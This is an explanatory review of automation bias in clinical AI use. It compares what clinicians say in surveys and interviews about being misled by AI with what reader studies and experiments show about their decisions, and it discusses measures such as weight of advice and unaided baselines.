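# What clinicians say about being misled by AI, compared with what their decisions show

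## Automation bias and the two ways of finding out about it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It matters in medicine because hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark up scans, suggest diagnoses and propose doses, while a clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. To find out whether a wrong suggestion misled a clinician, researchers can ask the clinician or compare the clinician's decisions with and without the suggestion. The two methods often give different results, because decisions tend to move towards wrong advice but few clinicians say that this happens to them.

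Suppose a radiologist reads head scans overnight for several hospitals. Software checks each scan for bleeding inside the skull, and it marks one clear despite a thin bleed along the edge of the brain. She looks, sees no bleed and signs the scan off as normal. A second scan the next day shows the bleed. When the department reviews the case, she says the AI made no difference because she reads every scan as if the software weren't there.

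The case is an invention, but the software and the answer are ordinary. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had such a detector at work. Four agreed that they tended to scrutinise a scan less thoroughly once the AI had labelled it negative. Two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey recorded no decisions, and Del Gaizo and colleagues treat the scrutiny answers as a description of what radiologists report, not as a measurement of what they do. Whether the other 61 look as hard as ever, nobody can tell from it. (Some of the 61 may also have ticked "neutral", which is no denial at all.)

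The radiologist in the example may well be right. People missed thin bleeds long before there was software to miss them too.

### Errors of following and errors of missing

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, applied it to errors that occur when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These include commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. The radiologist's missed bleed was an omission error if the AI had any part in it. Omission errors overlap with what psychologists call complacency, or reduced vigilance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the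 operator's attention.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

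Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An aid can improve people's work and still cause errors they would not have made alone, and a total score will not show these errors.

Airline pilots did much the same in a simulator. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This evidence covers both what the pilots said and what they did, which is rare in this field. However, they were stating a general rule, not saying whether the warning had misled them. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) adds that some pilots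 in such simulations "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared.

### Measuring influence in decisions

Most of the medical evidence on what clinicians do comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose correct answers the researchers know. Good software makes too few mistakes to produce many wrong suggestions in a small set, so researchers often plant some, called seeded errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a trial with seeded errors in three of six written cases. The review also covers a mammography experiment in which radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, to build up the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Sánchez notes that this error rate is far higher than that of software in clinical use. Such an experiment can show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but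 it provides very little evidence of how often software misleads them in ordinary practice.

The most direct sign of influence is a switch from a right answer, recorded before the clinician sees the AI's output, to a wrong one afterwards. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for such switches among 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 answers given with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were switches from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate. The rate must have been higher among the images where such a switch was possible, because the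 560 answers include cases where the AI was right or the person's first answer was already wrong.

However, people who read the same image twice, two weeks apart, do not always give the same answer. Someone who says 27% the first time and 24% the second has crossed the 25% line without help. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that read the images twice unaided, so an unknown part of the 38 may be ordinary variation between readings.

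An invented example shows how to separate the AI's effect from the changes readers make anyway when they read the same scans twice. Two groups of readers go through 100 scans without AI, then later go through the same 100 again. The second time, one group has an AI that is wrong on every scan, and the other group again works without AI. No real test would use an AI that is always wrong, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The figures are averages per reader.

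| First answer → second answer | Second reading with a wrong AI | Second reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 62 | 74 |
| Right → wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong → right | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong → wrong | 16 | 15 |
| Total right on second reading | 66 | 79 |

Both groups began with 80 right answers. In the AI group, 18 of these turned wrong, but 6 also turned wrong in the group without AI, so the AI accounts for roughly 12 of the 18. The other 6 would have turned wrong anyway, but the log doesn't show which 6 they are. If a reader says she would have got a particular one of the 18 wrong without the AI, she has about a one in three chance of being right.

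The bottom row of the table gives a different measure, accuracy with and without AI on the cases where the AI is wrong. The difference is 13 points. The readers who worked alone supply the unassisted baseline, meaning performance on the same or matched cases without AI. This comparison doesn't need a first answer from the reader, so it is the one to use when the AI's output is on the screen from the start, as it was for the radiologist with the head scan. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used this method. The experiment compared two kinds of mistake against a control condition without decision support: prescribing errors that participants missed when the software gave no alert, and false alerts that they acted on.

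In Skitka's simulator, only omission errors had a baseline, because participants working without the automated aid received no instructions from it to follow. In medicine, commission errors need a baseline too, because a doctor can reach the same wrong diagnosis or dose without the AI. Counting every wrong answer that matches the AI's will therefore overstate its influence.

Doses, percentages and risk scores are numbers, and with numbers a clinician can go part of the way. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

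weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 500 mg, the software recommends 300 mg, and the doctor settles on 400 mg. She moved −100 mg of the −200 mg between her first dose and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. If she had raised the dose to 600 mg, the weight would be −0.5, a move away from the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, with a first dose of 500 mg, advice of 490 mg and a final dose of 480 mg, the weight is 2.

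To avoid such values, some researchers use a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that size and the distance still left between the final answer and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues used it and got an average of 0.51. However, the variant ignores direction. The doctor who went from 500 to 600 against advice of 300 moved by 100 and ended up 300 away from the advice, so she scores 100/400, or 0.25, as if she had gone a quarter of the way towards it. Random variation between two readings also produces a positive score. The 0.51 is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than it appears to be. A regression in the same paper, which predicts the final answer from the person's own first estimate and the AI's, keeps the direction and gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. That weight is also imperfect evidence of reliance, because both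 estimates are based on the same tissue, and a second unaided estimate would probably correlate with the AI's to some degree too.

The weight of advice also doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was a mistake. A doctor who went halfway, scoring 0.5, improved on her first idea if the right dose was 300 mg but made it worse if the right dose was 500 mg. The score measures influence, which counts as automation bias only when the advice was wrong and checking would have caught the error.

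### Asking clinicians

Self-report, or testimony, is anything people say about their own conduct or its causes. Its value as evidence depends a good deal on when and how someone asks for it.

In interviews, clinicians explain themselves in their own words, usually well after the event and without the case in front of them. They can give reasons that no researcher would have thought to ask about. In a questionnaire, everyone responds to the same fixed statements, so the answers are easy to count but harder to interpret. Del Gaizo and colleagues asked radiologists whether, after a negative AI label, they "tend to scrutinize it less thoroughly than usual". To answer, a radiologist has to sum up months of shifts and compare them with her usual thoroughness, of which she has no record.

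Ratings after each case are collected much closer to the decision. Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study rated their confidence from 1 to 5 as they submitted each estimate. But confidence ratings alone don't show whether participants thought the AI had influenced their answers. The remaining method is thinking aloud, in which clinicians talk through a case while they work on it. This records their reasons before they can revise them in hindsight. It misses anything they don't put into words, such as a glance that ended too soon, and talking may make them more careful than they would be on a night shift.

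### What a denial denies

A denial here is a clinician's statement that the AI did not influence or mislead them, whether or not the clinician is sincere. The term covers quite different claims, and the radiologist's "it made no difference" could be any of them.

The radiologist may mean "I did not follow it". A log can provide evidence against this claim about her conduct, but only if it recorded an answer from before the AI's output appeared. A doctor who entered 500 mg, saw the AI's output of 300 mg and then signed for 300 mg would have trouble maintaining the same claim. The radiologist has no such earlier entry. She and the software both called the scan clear, but she could have reached that conclusion without following the software.

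Or she may mean "I followed it but had my own reasons". Perhaps the bleed looked to her like a streak artefact, a false mark produced by the scanner. She would then be accepting that her answer matched the AI's but denying that the AI caused it. No single case can test that claim, though a baseline partly can. In the invented table, right answers turned wrong three times as often when a wrong AI was present. Both groups faced streaks and other lookalikes, so these cannot explain the difference between the groups, although they may still explain her case.

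A participant who says "It was not wrong" is disputing the answer key, sometimes fairly. In Skitka's simulator, the gauges were correct by design. A scan from the next day is less conclusive, since the bleed may have started overnight. Rosbach and colleagues based their reference tumour cell percentages on public datasets whose annotations at least one expert pathologist had reportedly verified, but pathologists are well known to disagree on this task. A participant who answered 24% when the key gave 26% might reasonably dispute the key.

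A single agree-or-disagree questionnaire item cannot distinguish between these claims. When a survey finds that clinicians deny being influenced, its wording is worth checking to see which of the claims they were able to make.

### Averages and individuals

Clinicians' reports can be useful even if, on average, they report little influence from AI and their decisions show a lot. Imagine five doctors who say that software moves their doses 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the way towards its advice, while the logs show 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%. Every report is 30 points too low, but the reports rank the doctors correctly, and anyone who knew about the 30 points could correct for them. Now imagine five other doctors whose reports and logs both average 25% but are uncorrelated across individuals, so the doctor who reports the most influence is as likely as any other to have moved the least. No single report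 is of any use in this group, even though the averages match.

Skitka's students who had the aid guessed, on average, that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Their average opinion of the aid would have been a poor guide to that behavior. Across the 39 students in the analysis, however, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These were undergraduates who filled in a form after the flights, and none of the items that Skitka describes asked whether the aid had misled them, so their answers are not closely comparable to a clinician's denial of being misled.

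A study can also easily miss a correlation that exists. With six seeded errors per person, chance affects each score considerably, and when nearly everyone gives the same answer, there is hardly any variation to correlate. If someone had logged the decisions of all 65 radiologists in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues and grouped them by whether they agreed with the item on scrutiny, the analysis would have compared four people with 61.

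## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

The 65 radiologists in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues answered anonymously. They worked for a national teleradiology practice and could see the detector's findings drawn over the head scans as they read them.

The questionnaire had 15 statements, each with five possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". These seven bear on reliance:

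| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed or strongly agreed, of 65 |
|---|---|
| I look less thoroughly when the AI labels a scan negative | 4 (6.2%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 33 (50.8%) |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (30.8%) |
| The AI lowers my risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35.4%) |
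| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |
| The AI rarely misses important bleeds | 28 (43.1%) |

The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. The 95% confidence interval is 2.4 to 14.8% for looking less thoroughly and 0.8 to 10.5% for trusting the AI in a conflict. A larger survey might well find that one in ten radiologists admits to looking less thoroughly.

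The 3.1% figure covers only disagreements with the AI. The radiologist who missed the thin bleed agreed with the software, so her case falls under trusting the AI when it agrees, which half of the respondents said they did. Someone who trusts software only when it agrees with her will seldom make a new mistake by following it, but she may still skip a second look because the software agreed.

Twenty respondents said that false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. This is a form of influence, and five times as many people reported it as reported looking less carefully. Second-guessing is easier to admit than carelessness, but the difference may also be real. Only 12 of the 65 respondents found the frequency of false alerts acceptable, and fewer than half thought that the detector rarely missed an important bleed. Radiologists who hold those views have little reason to look less carefully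 when the software finds nothing.

Del Gaizo and colleagues do not treat the 6.2% as a measure of behaviour. They point out that people may slant their answers when asked about their own diligence, and they recommend controlled reader studies, audits or observation at work to find out what radiologists actually do.

### Colleagues, juniors and oneself

The teleradiologists answered only for themselves. Interviewers have also heard about colleagues, and there the answers change.

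Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one AI developer, most of them in Sweden, for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. A few had noticed automation bias in colleagues. One said that when the AI has pointed to something, some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision". Participants attributed this partly to how easy it is to click and move on, and one thought younger professionals were more easily swayed. When speaking about themselves, one participant did not expect ever to trust the AI blindly. Another said that "the fear is always about relying on it too much", but did not describe a time when they had done so. Participants also described clinicians who start out sceptical and end up uneasy when the AI has not reviewed an exam. Khumalo and Alaqra paraphrase this in the third person, so it is unclear whether anyone was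 speaking from experience.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. All used large language models such as ChatGPT, eight of them daily, most often for ideas about what a patient might have. Fourteen said that the clinical decision stays with the doctor. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one explained. Four said that younger or inexperienced doctors are more strongly influenced by AI, and the published tables show that all four were among the fourteen.

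The median age of these trainees was 34. They are roughly the group that senior colleagues worry about, and some of the trainees worried about people younger than themselves.

Saying that the decision stays with the doctor isn't quite a denial of influence, however. It is a claim about who has the last word, and a person with the last word can still have been swayed. Three of the trainees admitted strong influence on themselves, and at least one of the three was also among the fourteen. (How much they admitted is a little uncertain. One of the paper's tables has them admitting to strong influence, while the text has them admitting only that they were at risk of it.)

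Some senior clinicians also think that juniors treat AI differently than they do. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI daily on chest X-rays. One, with 28 years in the specialty, said that new graduates are more likely to trust AI output "without question". The study included only radiologists with at least five years' experience, so it did not collect new graduates' views. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a study of a possible prescribing aid, five of 13 experienced prescribers thought they would use such a tool differently from registrars (doctors still training in a specialty) and staff such as nurses and pharmacists.

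Some experts also expect the benefits to go to other people. Many of the experts in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* thought that AI would improve accuracy only for less experienced clinicians, and that they would use it as a "checker" themselves. Their belief that AI makes little difference to an expert either way is consistent, and it is easier to defend than a belief that AI helps them but never misleads them.

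The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, may explain these answers. The interviews don't establish this, because the answers could all be correct. In a hypothetical department of 20 radiologists where two routinely defer to the AI, the other 18 can truthfully say that they don't, and all 20 can truthfully say that they know a colleague who does. The seniors may also be right about the juniors. The melanoma interview study cites experimental work on skin cancer in which experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they felt confident, while inexperienced ones more often accepted output that contradicted their first decision.

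To catch a mistake, researchers would have to ask everyone in a group how often the AI sways them and how often it sways the group's average member. The two sets of answers would have the same average if everyone were right, so if people say on average that the AI sways them less often than it sways the average member, some of them are wrong about themselves or about the others. Neither Khumalo and Alaqra nor Dreher and colleagues report such ratings.

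### "I look first"

Clinicians who say that AI doesn't sway them often describe forming their own opinion before they look at the software's.

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues studied a large public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced commercial software that highlights possible abnormalities on CT scans. They held 43 interviews with consultants, registrars and radiographers (the staff who take the scans): 16 before the software arrived, nine during an eight-week rollout and 18 afterwards. They interviewed nine people at more than one stage. After the rollout, one consultant said they had usually written the report before looking at the AI's output, and "I don't tend to change the report". A second reviewed the lung nodules alone and then compared their findings with the software's. A third called the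 output clutter and usually ignored it.

A log of when each radiologist opened the AI images and when the report last changed would show whether these claims are true. Naicker and colleagues had no such log, so it is unclear how often the consultant who said "I don't tend to" actually does. They recommend that future studies combine interviews with usage logs and error rates.

Even when clinicians really do read first, the AI can still influence them by agreeing with them. Nine of the German trainees used a language model to check an assessment they had already made. One of them wanted only to have it confirmed, and another spoke of "a false sense of security" when the model comes up with the same idea. If a trainee's first idea was wrong, the model's agreement may stop her from finding out. A log would then show the same wrong answer before and after she used the AI, just as it would if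 the AI had had no effect.

### Clinicians who admit to deferring

Some clinicians say that AI changes their judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and gave reasons for any change they made. When they changed the BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, they cited greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement about as often as they cited a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. The residents were explaining a change they had just made in reading a particular image, rather than describing their general habits. The question did not imply that the AI had been wrong, so residents who cited trust in it were admitting that they had deferred to it, not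 that they had made a mistake.

Wording probably matters as much as timing. For *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026) surveyed 476 endoscopists worldwide in early 2023. About 37% agreed that AI will make endoscopists dependent on it or less skilled (the paper's abstract gives 34.8%). But when the statement was about themselves, 68% agreed that they feel more comfortable leaving a tiny polyp of a usually harmless type in the bowel if AI supports the diagnosis.

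So 68% of the sample said that they themselves would rely on the AI. The statement they agreed with was about comfort and didn't mention what happens if the AI has misjudged the polyp. Only 6% of the teleradiologists agreed with their statement, but it said that they looked "less thoroughly than usual", which sounds like a lapse. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to phrasing. Still, low agreement with a statement that sounds like a lapse is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

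In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of 57 respondents agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patient outcomes. Because that statement is impersonal, a clinician can agree with it and still believe that she doesn't over-rely on AI herself.

Many of the franker remarks are about the future. "I simply wouldn't check it anymore because I would just blindly rely on it," said a doctor in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. A radiologist in *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* worried that over-reliance might weaken confidence in their own judgement. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. Seven raised automation bias or dependence on AI, typically as a future risk, even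 though all 18 had already worked with AI. One of the 18 expected AI to make them more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes.

### Forecasts, volunteers and familiar interviewers

People often misjudge how they will behave with a tool they haven't used. Most of the endoscopists (62%) had no experience of AI in clinical practice, so they were guessing when they said what would make them comfortable. The Brisbane interviews give some idea of how such guesses turn out. Before the software arrived, a registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it", and consultants hoped it would lighten the registrars' load. Afterwards, one consultant was ignoring it and another thought it "more work than less". These were mostly different people, so the interviews don't track individual changes of mind, but the software didn't match what the department as a whole had expected.

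Another problem is that clinicians who volunteer for interviews may not be typical. Khumalo and Alaqra tried to recruit 135 people and interviewed 19. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, all of whom had some familiarity with AI. Chupetlovska and colleagues recruited 18 of 23 radiologists, but seven of those 18 had worked on training, testing or developing AI. It is hard to say which way this biases the answers. Enthusiasts may rely on AI more than most clinicians and feel less need to hide it, but they are also more likely to have read about automation bias and to know what a careful user is supposed to say.

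Participants' answers may also depend on who recruits and interviews them. In Brisbane, an investigator embedded in the department sent out the invitations, and the interviewer knew the department from earlier work, though he had no authority over anyone there. The German interviewer was a general practice trainee himself, and some of the participants already knew the researchers. Participants might admit more to a fellow trainee than to a professor, or they might be equally reluctant to look gullible in front of a peer. Both papers acknowledge that participants may have given answers that made them look good.

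Neither interviewer had built the software under discussion. When developers interview users of their own tool, a user who says "it misled me" is both admitting a mistake and criticizing the interviewer's work, so users would probably say it less often. Ties to a developer could have a similar effect even with a neutral interviewer. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants met regularly with the product developers at the company that made the AI.

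### What interviews can and cannot find

Interviews turn up details that a record of decisions leaves out. A Brisbane consultant held reports back for a few hours before signing them, in case more AI output arrived. Another said radiologists could not simply skip the extra images because "if it's on a screen, you have to comment on it". A third used the software only to spot things, then went back to the ordinary scan because the AI's version obscured some detail. Staff also described local failures, saying that most radiographers had not heard about the rollout, that the output was sometimes missing, and that the software had circled faeces in the bowel on one scan.

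Details like these can change how one reads the decision data. Some of the teleradiologists wrote that the AI's output was delayed or unavailable when they dictated their reports, and one feared that it "could potentially 'frame' me". Suppose a log shows that a radiologist and the software both missed a bleed. If she signed her report before the AI's result appeared, the result cannot have caused her miss, even though the case looks like an omission error. She could tell researchers that she signed first, which a log without reliable times would not show.

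A clinician cannot report an influence she never noticed, such as looking at a scan more briefly because the software had labelled it clear. If asked about it later, she can only infer an answer from how carefully she believes she reads, so she may sincerely overstate or understate the software's influence.

Clinicians also can't report errors they accepted without noticing. Twelve of the 17 German trainees had caught language models giving false or contradictory information, often invented references, and five had noticed little or none (one trainee appears in both groups). As one trainee remarked, noticing that an answer is wrong takes "a certain amount of knowledge". The five may have received fewer wrong answers, or they may have missed more of them.

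Interviewees for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* suggested that the software should withhold its output until the clinician had recorded an opinion. The clinician would then record whether the output had changed it. The interviewees proposed this as a guard against automation bias, but it would also preserve some of what clinicians don't remember, including their initial opinion, which the radiologist in the missed-bleed case had no record of. They added that the recording should be as automatic as possible so that clinicians could concentrate on the decision.

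## Experiments and hospital records on wrong AI advice

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in medicine is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

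These gaps compare mammograms with right suggestions to those with wrong ones, so they include the help that the right suggestions gave. If the least experienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point gap. Later experiments also had unaided readings of the same images, which makes the harm from wrong suggestions easier to separate.

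### Cancers that the AI missed

A later eye-tracking study at the University of Nottingham appeared in the journal *Radiology* on 14 July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the same work, describes ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from the company Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores them up to 100. Pathology results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer. The researchers chose this set because the software missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

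Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% (ten cancers) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

All ten readers probably did worse with incorrect AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the drop in performance. If the researchers used the exact form of their test on each reader's two scores, that is the smallest p-value possible with ten readers, and it requires all ten to have changed in the same direction. If each reader were equally likely to improve or get worse, that would happen about twice in 1,000 times.

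However, everyone read without AI first, so something else about the second round may have contributed. This is a serious possibility because the median reader recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women for further tests with the AI (eight or nine) than without it (11). If readers had simply followed the AI, its false alarms should have led them to recall more. Median specificity, the share of women without cancer whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%.

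The readers recalled fewer women in both sets of cases, whether or not there was a cancer. A general reluctance to recall would have this effect. The AI may have caused that reluctance, for instance if readers took unmarked tissue to be safe and found low scores reassuring. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the software had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. Alternatively, the readers may have become more cautious about recalls after a first pass through an unusual set of cases. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no group that read the set twice without AI. The drop was larger for the missed cancers (four or five cases) than for the false alarms (two or three), which is some evidence that the missing mark itself affected readers' decisions.

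The eye-tracking results point the same way, but the changes were small. In the cases with a missed cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one spot, so this is about one fixation fewer in half a minute. In the false-alarm cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the abstract places them in the false alarms, and so does a passage from the paper that Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes.)

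According to the same passage, eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. This suggests that reading order doesn't fully explain the change, because people should read all the images faster the second time. But only six of the 60 images were normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so a change in that group would have been easy to miss.

Taib and colleagues interpret the drop in fixations as reduced search effort. But one fewer fixation in half a minute seems too small a change to account for losing nearly half of the cancers. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, which a count of fixations would not reveal.

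In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but a cancer it hasn't marked lies in the area that now gets less attention.

In ordinary screening, the first situation is far more common than in the Nottingham test set. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). A screening programme can therefore find more cancers even if its radiologists miss some they would have caught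 without the software. The 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the AI misses, and it comes from ten people who used one company's product and had little experience with it.

### Changing an answer already given

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested how well looking at the images first protects radiologists from wrong AI advice, in a *European Radiology* study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart. They worked without AI in the first phase, with an AI's suggested grade in the second, and with both the grade and a heatmap of the image regions behind it in the third. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

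The radiologists saw some of the altered grades before making their own decision, and in the second phase they adopted 65 of these 180 wrong grades (36.1%). For the other altered grades, they recorded their own answer before the AI's appeared. They then revised a correct answer towards the wrong grade in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), four fewer than when they saw the AI's grade first.

The 33.9% is stronger evidence of influence than the other figure. Neighbouring grades are easy to confuse, so some of the 65 radiologists' readings in the first group would have matched the altered grade anyway. In the second group, the 33.9% are readings where the radiologist recorded the right answer and then replaced it in the same session. Ordinary variation between readings weeks apart could explain some of the pathologists' changes in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, but it cannot explain these. As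 in that study, the rate may understate the effect, because the 180 readings seem to include some where the first answer was already wrong.

With heatmaps, both rates fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps only in the last phase, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity could explain part of the drop. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and the wrong grades were planted deliberately, so Pesapane and colleagues do not offer the rates as estimates for ordinary screening.

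Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to prevent the effect either. In the trial with planted errors, which Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors, based in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were given recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases. Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning. Doctors given the planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the others 84.9%.

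These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the affected cases was about 23 points. Nobody in the trial worked without the chatbot, so the 23 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. All the doctors were trained, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Because the groups were assigned at random, the trial does establish that the quality of the advice affected the doctors' answers, even though the doctors had learned to check the advice and could ignore it.

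The influence of wrong AI advice also appears larger or smaller depending on which decision researchers record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging graded each image and separately chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, their grades became only slightly less accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance, but their management choices became clearly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had the right grade, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, and could truthfully have said that the AI had not changed how she read the image.

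### Doctors who mostly resisted

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. Each doctor looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. On average, the AI's prediction was wrong for two or three of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to answer before they saw the AI's prediction and others to see it from the start. They also varied the explanation shown with the prediction: a confidence score alone, a heatmap, similar images, or a few lines of text from a language model.

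Without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Zewe wrote in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance", and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* called their expertise a "firewall".

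Neither article mentions the 11.5%, which left little room for wrong advice to lower accuracy. At that rate, a doctor without help would correctly diagnose only about 0.3 of the 2.5 photographs the AI got wrong. Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where wrong advice replaces one wrong answer with another. For example, a doctor might diagnose psoriasis from a photograph of pityriasis rosea, a common rash, then switch to Lyme disease after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion. She has followed the advice, but her score stays the same because both answers are wrong.

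Other figures in the same results are better evidence of resistance. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so doctors could have matched that score by copying its prediction into first place, but they scored about 33%. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis was anywhere among their three answers rose much further, from 16.1% to about 60%. They seem to have often added the AI's suggestion to the list without putting it first. A radiologist who has to choose a single grade can't compromise in this way and must either keep her own grade or give it up.

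Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison supports the idea that training protects people, because both groups did the same task. The study's comparison with 623 members of the public is much weaker evidence, because the public only had to tell melanoma from an ordinary mole. They were right about 70% of the time without help, which left plenty of room for their accuracy to fall, and it fell by 15 to 21 points when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues caution that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

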